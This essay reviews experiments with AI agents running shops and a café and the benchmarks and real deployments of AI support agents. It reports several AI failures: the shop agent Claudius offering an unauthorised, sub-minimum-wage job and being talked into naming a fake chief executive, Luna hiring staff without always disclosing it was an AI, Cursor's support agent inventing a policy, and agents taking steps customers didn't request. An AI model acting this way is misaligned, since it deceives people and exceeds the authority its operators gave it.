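Claudius and Cash were still easy to talk into things. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they cost more than that, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans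 such contracts.

Few human shopkeepers have heard of that law either, so the onions are only moderate evidence of bad judgement. Claudius's response to a report of shoplifting is stronger evidence. It offered to hire the employee who had reported the thefts as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Another time, an employee claimed without evidence that everyone in his part of the company had voted on a name for the new boss. Claudius believed him and, after some more joking, announced that a member of staff called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take the post back.

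By then Anthropic's staff had begun to lose interest in tricking the shop, which made its results look better than they might have elsewhere. So Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break both the old and new versions in their newsroom. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit. People quickly manipulated it, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the Journal's account that it gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. It finished more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

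An ordinary shop might have lost less, because most customers aren't reporters looking for a good story. But the trial suggests that part of the improvement in Anthropic's office came from customers who had stopped trying, which a shop open to the public can't rely on.

### A shop on Union Street

Andon Market, a much larger project, opened on 10 April 2026 on an upscale street in San Francisco. Its manager, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs obtained the permits and leased the space for $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years. It gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card, a phone line, email and the security camera feeds, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Fortune describes the company's businesses as teams of agents, in which a lead agent delegates purchasing, customer messages and deliveries to others.

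Working from that one instruction, Luna chose the brand, the stock and the opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It found decorators through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It also advertised for shop workers, interviewed them by phone and chose two. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

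Luna handled other parts of the hiring less well. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and didn't always tell them it was an AI. Luna said that disclosing this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

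The shop workers earned $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. SFist claims in the headline of *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) that Luna pays women less. There were too few workers to tell whether the pay gap had anything to do with sex.

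Luna's purchases were often odd. The stock in April included four copies of a book about mushrooms, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and later offered them for sale. It once tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, perhaps because that country is near the top of a menu of locations. It also couldn't draw its logo, a smiling face, the same way twice.

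Luna had trouble with things that anyone standing in the shop could see. The goods had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna. When a reporter from NBC News (2026) tried to buy a candle, Luna asked which one, but the candle had no label. Luna also told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it didn't. The phone ran on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheaper and more easily confused model than the one that did the ordering. Andon Labs could presumably fix some of these errors by paying for a better model.

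The day after the store opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking for someone to come in. It also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, but the team discussed the plan and changed it. Spider's Web reports that mistakes in the rota closed the store for several days.

The early accounts showed a loss of about $13,000. Luna estimated that the store needed to make around $500 a day to break even. Rent is $250 a day and one worker at $23 an hour for eight hours costs $184, which leaves $66 for everything else. That is far too little to cover stock if the $500 refers to sales, so the estimate is more plausible if it refers to what remains after the cost of the goods.

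KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) called Luna "reportedly profitable" in late April, but gave no figures. In August, The Next Web reported that the store had still not made a profit and that Andon Labs had never expected it to.

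It is hard to judge Luna by those results. Felix Johnson, the store's human lead, said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that he and his colleagues were "not pushing sales" but seeing what went right and wrong. An independent visitor, in iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, saw few customers and two employees who seemed to have nothing to do. A human manager might have had them selling harder. But some customers came only because an AI ran the store, and Andon Market itself conceded after 13 days, on the blog it publishes in Luna's voice, that novelty wouldn't keep the store going through a three-year lease.

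Two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, had a worse time when they tried to buy something in June. Luna was offline, and the employee wasn't allowed to take cash, cards or app payments. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent contradictory instructions and payment links that didn't work. Their two mugs arrived broken. The shop needed its AI manager for every sale and had no arrangement for when it was offline, so better stock planning wouldn't have helped them.

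### Late for 17 shifts out of 23

In August, Luna became known for firing a shop worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It sent the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no steps to end the contract.

According to The Next Web, Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the rules it had written and to consider whether the worker was still right for the job. Luna then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

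Luna made the recommendation and the people agreed with it, so in that sense a company could fairly call this an AI decision. But the people had already done a manager's most important task, noticing that the matter needed a decision. Luna only had to find a document and apply it to a worker who had been late about three-quarters of the time.

Petersson concluded that Luna wasn't harsher than a person, since a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. That may be true, but Luna was slow because it forgot the policy. The delay would count in Luna's favour if it had weighed the policy against the worker's circumstances and chosen to be patient. The same forgetfulness could hurt a worker who had done nothing wrong, for example if Luna forgot a promise of holiday.

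The policy was in Luna's records all along, so more storage wouldn't have helped. The simulated vending agent had the same problem, since it wrote a summary every day but never reread one. Luna seems to have shown more initiative in opening the shop than in running it. The Next Web's claim that every important decision Luna made followed a human prompt is too strong, because the site also reports that Luna chose the stock and the staff after a single general instruction.

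Some local coverage focused more on the publicity than on the decision. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) wrote that the store had no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs, and admitted that writing about it helped with that marketing.

### A café with no stove

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, eight days after the San Francisco store. Its manager, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, an Associated Press report, Mona had brief instructions to make the café profitable, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if it needed them.

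As in San Francisco, the opening went well. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and chose whom to hire. Getting a permit is a fairly good test, because the official who grants it has no reason to go easy on an experiment.

The ordering went badly from the first week. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called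 it the "Hall of Shame".

Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Once an order drops out of the context, she said, Mona "completely forgets" having made it.

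That could explain why an agent buys napkins it already has. It doesn't explain the eggs, since Mona needed to know what equipment the kitchen had, not what it had ordered before. It also doesn't explain the canned tomatoes, which were a reasonable way to reduce waste but a poor choice for sandwiches. The explanation is also a little awkward for Andon Labs, because one of the fixes that had helped Claudius the year before was a stock record that the agent could always see.

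The café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods by early May, but less than $5,000 of its budget was left. Landymore attributes the spending to needless supplies. The Associated Press reports that much of it went on one-time opening costs. This is more believable, since even 3,000 gloves don't cost thousands of dollars.

In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak called Mona a surprisingly good boss and said he was free to give his opinion and add his own items to the menu. He preferred the job to his previous café jobs. But Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is bad manners in Sweden. Grzelczak's freedom over the menu may have been one of the café's strengths, but it means that he did some of the managing.

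*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, it spent at least as much on tokens for its AI model as it took from customers. If each purchase came to $10, sales would be under $100 a day, compared with more than $200 a day in the first weeks. Curious visitors had probably stopped coming. If Mona had to pay for its computing from the café's takings, as in the thought experiment about giving an AI shopkeeper a need, there would often have been nothing left for the rent or the baristas' wages.

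Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) gives a reason for the low sales, though it is a second-hand report and gets the café's opening month wrong. According to the article, Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Over the summer, after detecting that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball, which keeps for a long time at room temperature. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

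Ordering no fresh food solved the waste problem, but a manager tracking profit would ask what else it did and would probably have noticed people walking out. Mona wasn't in the room, and it worked in cycles of about 30 minutes, according to Business Today. A till records only purchases, so an agent that learns about the café from the till may never find out about customers who leave with nothing. If nobody told Mona about them, the missing pastries show a gap in the information it had. If the baristas did tell it and it changed nothing, it had replaced the goal of profit with avoiding waste. An experimenter could test this by giving Mona a daily count of people who left without buying and seeing whether it ordered cinnamon buns again.

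### Who did the work

The four cases differ in how much people had to do, and not always in the way their publicity suggests.

| | Office shop, first phase | Office shop, second phase | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business decisions | Claudius | Claudius, with Cash and Clothius | Luna, but Andon Labs handled personnel matters | Mona, with baristas adding to the menu |
| Physical work | Andon Labs staff | Andon Labs and Anthropic staff | Shop workers and decorators | Baristas |
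| Payments to suppliers | Andon Labs played the wholesaler | People, because Claudius couldn't pay | Luna, with a company card | Mona had a budget and wholesale accounts |
| Rescue from mistakes | Anthropic and Andon Labs staff | Anthropic staff and the project's overseers | Andon Labs and the shop workers | Baristas |
| Legal employer | No employees | No employees | Andon Labs | Presumably Andon Labs, which runs the café |

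Luna had more freedom with money than Claudius, which made it more autonomous, but its power over people was limited. If Luna cancelled a shift, for instance, people at Andon Labs arranged the worker's pay. Andon Labs employs the workers so that, in its words, "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone." This is a decent way to run an experiment, but it doesn't fit well with Petersson's description of a business with zero human "decision-makers".

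Some of this help doesn't count against the AI managers. A human café manager also relies on baristas to make the coffee, and a good barista will warn her that eggs explode. But when people had to tell an AI manager to read its own rules, or to take the chief executive's job back from Mihir, they were managing it.

It is unclear how much of that help the agents needed. Help was available from the start, whereas agents in Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation had to try alone first. People also stepped in when they saw something wrong. Without help, Luna might have found the attendance policy a week later or not at all.

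### What improved and what came back

Each manager can be rated on the six abilities the job requires. These ratings are rough because nobody tested the abilities separately.

| | Office shop, first phase | Office shop, second phase | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a purpose | Poor: gave stock away | Better: few weeks at a loss | Mixed: held its prices but forgot its policy | Poor: cut waste and lost customers |
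| Learning from mistakes | Poor: discounts returned within days | Better, mostly through procedures people imposed | Poor with the lateness | Poor: forgot earlier orders |
| Knowing the physical situation | Poor: promised to deliver in person | Better on delivery times | Poor: wrong about the tea | Poor: eggs and no stove |
| Taking initiative | Mixed: new service, but ignored the $100 | Mixed: acted on bad ideas | Good at opening, weaker later | Good at opening, weaker later |
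| Resisting manipulation | Good on harmful requests, poor on discounts | Poor: the onions and Mihir | Refused one discount, otherwise little tested | Little tested |
| Knowing when to ask | Poor: quoted prices without checking | Poor: offered an illegal wage | Poor: let the lateness run on | Poor: bought eggs before asking |

Some of the earlier faults went away. The second version of Claudius checked its costs before quoting a price, and usually made a profit on what it sold. Petersson told NBC News that earlier vending agents kept buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy, and that Luna understood its finances better. Luna also refused when a reporter asked for a discount on a candle, saying, "Sorry, no freebies, even for first-timers." Claudius would very likely have given in. None of the later managers is known to have promised, as the first Claudius did,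 to deliver an order in person wearing a blazer.

Builders can point out that these repairs took less than a year and didn't require a new kind of AI. But the most effective one worked because people had identified the mistake and written a procedure to prevent it. That procedure covered quoting prices, so it didn't help Claudius decide what to offer a security guard.

The AI managers of both new businesses again forgot things and didn't know what was physically on the premises, though they ran on models from different companies. The Next Web concluded, "The commerce gets better and the discernment does not." Commerce did improve for Claudius, but Mona's café was selling less in November than in May despite a newer model. The claim about discernment is a little unfair to Luna, which could at least say no, whether it had learned to or its model already could.

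This pattern fits the view of some sceptics that the lack of continual learning is the main obstacle. But it doesn't prove them right, because Andon Labs changed Mona's model partway through, and the season alone would make any manager's orders in November differ from those in May.

### No human manager to compare with

Andon Market's losses are hard to interpret because nobody gave a human manager the same premises, budget and instructions, with staff who had also been told they needn't push sales. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and a good human manager might also have failed with a rent of $7,500 a month and a stock of candles. Claudius, by contrast, sold to colleagues in a busy office and paid no shop rent, so the profits alone are not enough to conclude that it was the better shopkeeper.

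Andon Labs could run a simple, fair comparison by renting two similar shops, giving one to Luna and the other to an experienced manager, and having the same people on call for both. One pair of shops would provide only weak evidence, since a shop's success can depend on something like a bus stop outside the door, but it would be better than having no comparison at all.

Most of what people know about these businesses also comes from the companies behind them. Anthropic makes the models that ran two of the three, and Andon Labs earns its money by testing AI systems for their developers. Neither seems to have hidden its failures, and Anthropic published some that make its own product look ridiculous, so the reports of failure are fairly credible. But the published stories are a poor guide to how often things went wrong, because these experiments get attention when the AI does something strange,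 whether it succeeds or fails. A month of on-time milk deliveries gets less attention than eggs in a café with no stove.

The outside visitors are a useful check, although each saw only a small part of the business. Torous and Noorily found a failure unrelated to odd stock, and the visitors to the café in November found the food missing. The most helpful addition would be a complete log of every time someone at Andon Labs reminded, corrected or overruled one of its AI managers, including routine cases.

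## How far support lines work without people

If AI agents can deal with the public alone anywhere, a support line is a likely place, because the job is narrower than running a shop. The company has written down most of the rules, each case is short, and a person can usually take over. Support lines also keep part of the log that the AI-managed shops lack, because their software can record every case that an AI agent passes to a person.

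Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 680,676 support chats on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. The average chat lasted less than eight minutes, so a mistake had much less time to grow than one in a shop's stock order. Taobao's human workers followed decision trees that gave them replies and actions for common situations.

The job becomes more open-ended when a customer wants something the rules don't cover, such as a mended zip instead of a refund. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) reports that many requests are simple, but a meaningful share involve goals that depend on each other or instructions for when the first choice isn't possible. Angry customers add another difficulty because they may refuse to answer questions or leave.

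### A test with a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that many researchers now use for support agents. The team worked at Sierra, a company that builds such agents. In each task, one language model plays a customer, with private instructions about who they are and what they want. Another runs the support agent, which has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The original test had 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

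In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is returning the bottle and its messages include 54.04 and 41.64. The software checks this, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

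Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass this check and still break the rules, for example by returning the bottle before the customer has confirmed. The check also works only if each task has a single correct outcome under the policy. This excludes situations the policy doesn't cover, where a good employee would have to use judgement, so a high score is little evidence of how well an agent handles the most open-ended part of the job.

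GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded at about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

### Getting it right every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent treats the same request the same way each time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is:

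C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent handles Maria's refund ten times and gets it right eight times. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attempts, and both attempts succeed in 28 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Researchers do this for every task and average the results.

Agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^8:

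| How an agent might average 90% | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| It succeeds 90% of the time at every task | 43% |
| It always succeeds at half the tasks, and succeeds 80% of the time at the others | 58% |
| It always succeeds at nine tasks in ten, and never at the tenth | 90% |

In the middle row, for instance, pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸, which is about 0.58. A company would probably prefer the agent in the last row if it could recognise the tasks the agent fails and send them to its staff, because the agent in the first row might fail at any task.

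GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks, its average chance of completing the same task eight times in a row, was about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been far more reliable at some tasks than at others.

Pass^8, the chance that an agent handles the same request correctly in all eight of eight attempts, is more useful to a company than to a customer. The company may receive the same request thousands of times and want to know whether it can stop checking the answers. A customer normally makes a request, such as for a refund, only once, so pass^8 isn't her chance of getting it.

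### Harder tests and better scores

A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added technical support for mobile phones, where customers have to do some of the steps themselves. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of acting alone.

Leading models now do well on all three kinds of task. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) report in *J-tau* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81% to 87% on the English versions after they corrected a fault in the scoring. On their Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 91% on the airline tasks, 85% on the shop tasks and 99% on phone support.

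Scores are lower when the agent has to find the relevant policy itself. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a banking test, released in March 2026, in which the rules are spread over 698 documents. A typical task needs information from about 19 of them and nine or ten tool calls. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt. When Sierra gave agents the right documents, the best result was about 40%, so difficulty finding documents explains only some of the failures.

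GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. By December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, with two other models less than a point behind. Part of the rise may come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test, but models have clearly improved within a year.

Sierra found that the best agents search the documents again when a customer brings up something new, such as a medical emergency. They also stop once they have done what the customer asked, while weaker agents take steps the customer didn't ask for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a new card. An agent therefore needs to take initiative and know when to ask, even in a job with hundreds of pages of rules.

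*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated customers who had emotions such as frustration, anxiety or disappointment. If the agent kept asking unnecessary questions, the customer could end the conversation, and the agent then failed the task. This table compares some results from the tests, though the number of repeated attempts differs between them.

| Model and test | Average success | All repeated attempts succeed |
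|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, online shop | 61% | 25% (8 attempts) |
| GPT-5.2, banking | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
| GPT-5.5, banking | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
| GLM-5.3, emotional customers played by GLM-5.2 | 78.6% | 66.5% (3 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, emotional customers played by Qwen3 | 55.9% | 32.2% (3 attempts) |

GLM-5.3 succeeded at all three attempts on 66.5% of tasks when one model played the customer, but on only 31.7% when the other did. The scores don't show how much harm the emotions did, since these tasks also needed about twice as many tool calls as the original ones.

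Phone calls are harder for AI agents than text. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text, but voice agents completed only 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. These figures may already be out of date. Victor Barres, who helped develop several of the tests, reported in May 2026 that in about eight months voice agents had closed most of the gap with non-reasoning text models.

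### Mistakes in the tests

These tests can mark a correct answer wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any others. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, so the agent correctly answers $708. The grading software marks this wrong because the answer key lists $1,628, which includes the cancelled reservations.

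Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Researchers have since repaired many tasks, and Sierra added corrections from outside contributors in its March 2026 release. But Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks in the version they used were unsolvable or had no single right answer. In some, the customer has several payment cards and no instructions about which to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the one in the answer key.

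Yano and colleagues also found a scoring fault that made some weak models look excellent. When a model repeatedly returned an empty reply, the software treated this as a technical problem and left the attempt out of the score. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks this way. When the researchers counted these attempts as failures, as a customer who got no reply would, its score fell to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the high scores of the strongest models.

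### Real people in place of simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 of the original tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the agent's job easier than people did.

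One reason is that simulated customers are unusually helpful. They tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person may just ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, about half of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of those from human participants. The participants were playing a role and had no refund at stake, so real customers who had lost money might be harder to deal with.

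The people often disagreed with the automatic score as well. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the software marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes. Faulty tasks may explain some of the disagreement. But customers don't know every rule either, and may be happy with a refund the policy forbids. A company needs to know both whether customers are satisfied and whether the agent followed the policy.

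Simulations also represent some customers better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. They also underestimated agents' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. *UserProxyBench* (2026) adds that a simulated customer may reveal information too early, invent facts or stop too soon, so the agent isn't doing the task the researchers intended.

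### Klarna's 700 agents

The best-known claim about a real support line comes from Klarna, a Swedish payments company that uses an AI assistant built with OpenAI. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. The announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as people did, and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. It also said customers resolved their problems in less than two minutes, down from 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million financial benefit.

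The figure of 700 is plausible as a measure of volume. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 422,000 hours, or a month's work for roughly 2,600 people at 160 hours each. But support staff often handle several chats at once. Taobao's workers averaged about three, and 700 people could have done the work by handling nearly four at a time.

The comparison between two minutes and 11 minutes is less informative, because the assistant may have received most of the simple questions, which people would also have answered faster than average. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the assistant solved problems, but it is Klarna's own figure after only one month.

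Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that putting costs first had lowered the quality of service. Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian summary, reports that he wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna had begun a trial of remote support staff who logged in when needed.

The trial had only two workers at the time, though news reports often present it as the company giving up on AI. The company still expected its total staff to fall from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. By November, according to CXM (2025), Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million.

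IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* (July 2026) reports that Klarna has resumed recruiting support staff for complex cases. This is consistent with the larger figure for the assistant's work, because a company can automate more routine chats and still need people for the others. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Klarna's workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to 3,000 in early 2026. But the drop covers the whole company and includes people who left for other reasons, so it doesn't measure how well the support line works without people.

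### Smaller teams and an invented policy

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer reversal. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that team leaders had to answer them. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and conceded that the jobs weren't redundant. Even the bank's own figure was weak support for the cuts, since 2,000 calls a week split among 45 people is about nine each per working day.

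Salesforce made a much larger reduction. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so he had a commercial reason to emphasise their success. Some of the support staff also moved to other jobs in the company. If his figures are right, Salesforce still needed thousands of people for support.

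Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has an AI chatbot that can handle about 47% of enquiries. The company retrained many of its support workers as interior design advisers. IBTimes UK, which reports this, also repeats a CNBC claim that around half of companies that replaced employees with AI had to rehire. That claim is second-hand and isn't limited to support, so it is weak evidence of how often companies have to rehire support staff.

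An AI support agent that doesn't know the answer can make one up, as happened at Cursor, a maker of programming software. In April 2025, customers found that logging in on one device logged them out on another. When one asked why, the company's AI agent replied, falsely, that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Some customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions before a co-founder apologised and said the agent had been wrong.

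The agent answered promptly without involving any staff. If the customer had believed the reply and left, the company might have recorded the case as a success.

### Counting a case as resolved

Companies often report the share of cases that their AI agents resolve without a person. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 requests in a week and sends the 600 simplest to its AI agent. Staff don't step in on 480 of these, so the shop reports that its agent resolves 80% of the cases it handles. But 90 of those 480 customers gave up, and another 90 came back the next week with the same problem. The agent solved only the other 300, or 30% of all requests.

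In the Taobao study, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers in August 2024 to supervise an AI agent while also handling other chats themselves, and another 345 to handle all their chats without it. Only 5.8% of chats in the study involved problems standard enough for the AI agent. It took on 11,069 chats, and people stepped in during 65% of them. If the 5.8% share also holds for the workers supervising the agent, it finished only about 2% of their chats alone.

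Models in 2024 were much weaker than current ones, so that share may well be higher now. The study is still useful because Wang and colleagues compared the AI agent's chats with similar chats that people handled from the start.

| What happened in the AI agent's chats | Share | Length | Customers returning within a week | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | 65% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
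| Software called a person because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software called a person because the customer was upset | 8.6% | 41% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| A supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer, on weak evidence | 0.52 lower |

When nobody stepped in, the AI agent was much quicker than people, and its customers were about as likely to return with the same problem as customers helped by people. That is a success, even though customers gave it lower ratings. Only 17% of all chats in the study received a rating, so customers who left no rating might have felt differently. Some customers who didn't return may also have given up without a solution.

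Human support doesn't always solve the problem either. In the study, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. A fair comparison has to use the same measure for people and AI agents, rather than count every chat a person closes as a success.

The upset customers are the most worrying group. By the time the software brought in a person, the conversation had usually been going wrong for a while. The workers who took over sent fewer messages and tried less hard to find a solution than in other cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats were beyond saving. Earlier takeovers by supervisors went better, though supervisors may have chosen cases that were easier to save. Having a person available is a poor safeguard if the AI agent or its monitoring software brings them in too late.

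Workers who supervised the AI agent received slightly higher ratings on the chats they handled themselves, apparently because they could give those chats more attention. An AI agent can therefore improve a support line even when it does only a small part of the work alone.

### Evidence of agency in support work

A high success rate on routine work is weak evidence of agency, since a simple refund program might score 100% on pass^8 for a faulty raincoat. The water bottle task is more informative because the agent must find out which choice saves the customer more money. An experimenter could change the prices so that the exchange saves more than the return. An agent that then chose the exchange, with the same instructions, would be adapting its actions to their effects, as Kenton and colleagues require. If it did so in many cases, Dennett's followers would have good reason to credit it with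 beliefs about the prices and the goal of saving the customer money. Sierra's finding that strong agents search again when a customer's situation changes is modest evidence of the same kind.

These results don't help much in deciding whether AI agents qualify under the two narrower views of agency, because an agent can score high without having anything to lose or being answerable for what it tells customers. Cursor's co-founder had to apologise for the invented policy, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's bad advice. Better agents would make fewer such mistakes, but a company would still need someone to correct the rest.

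## Whether success at separate tasks adds up to doing a job

A support line gives its AI agent one case at a time, each with a customer's request, but the manager of the gift shop has to work out for herself what needs doing. For example, she has to realize in September that the shop will need wrapping paper for Christmas.

AI agents now succeed at a growing share of the separate tasks that researchers set them. Some people conclude that AI is taking over jobs piece by piece, since a job consists of tasks. Others reply that a job also includes finding the tasks, deciding which matter most and bearing the consequences.

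Supporters of the piece-by-piece view reasonably answer that finding tasks is also a task. The gift shop's scaffold could prompt the model every Monday to read the shop's records and list what needs doing, in order of priority. Software could therefore do this part of the job in principle, but the results are hard to grade. An engineer can check a refund against the policy, but an item missing from Monday's list might not cause a problem until December. The dispute is therefore about how well AI agents do the parts of a job that have no set answers to check against, and most tests leave those parts out.

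### A make-believe software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company with its own websites, files and chat system. Its 175 tasks cover programming, project management, finance and other office work. A language model plays the agent's colleagues, and in one task the agent has to contact the right finance director to clear up ambiguous questions.

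Xu and colleagues tried to describe each task so clearly that a human worker wouldn't need further instructions from whoever set it. They also divided it into checkpoints worth a number of points. Simple programs checked most of these, and a language model judged the ones that were harder to score. An agent completed a task only by passing every checkpoint, but it could earn partial credit:

partial score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if it passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

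The best agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points, but somebody would have had to finish or redo about seven tasks in ten.

Xu and colleagues cautioned against using their results to predict whether AI would fully automate any particular job. They hadn't covered all the tasks in any occupation, and had mostly chosen tasks with clear goals.

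Later tests use newer models and more tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reused the simulated company and gave agents a much larger set of tools. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis published results for 657 tasks in 40 simulated office applications, including versions of Gmail and Slack. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, completing 48.6% of its objectives without breaking a rule. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a 45.9% pass rate for Gemini 4 Carbon on 122 longer professional tasks. The model's average score was 77.4%, so here too the agent apparently did much of the work on tasks it didn't pass.

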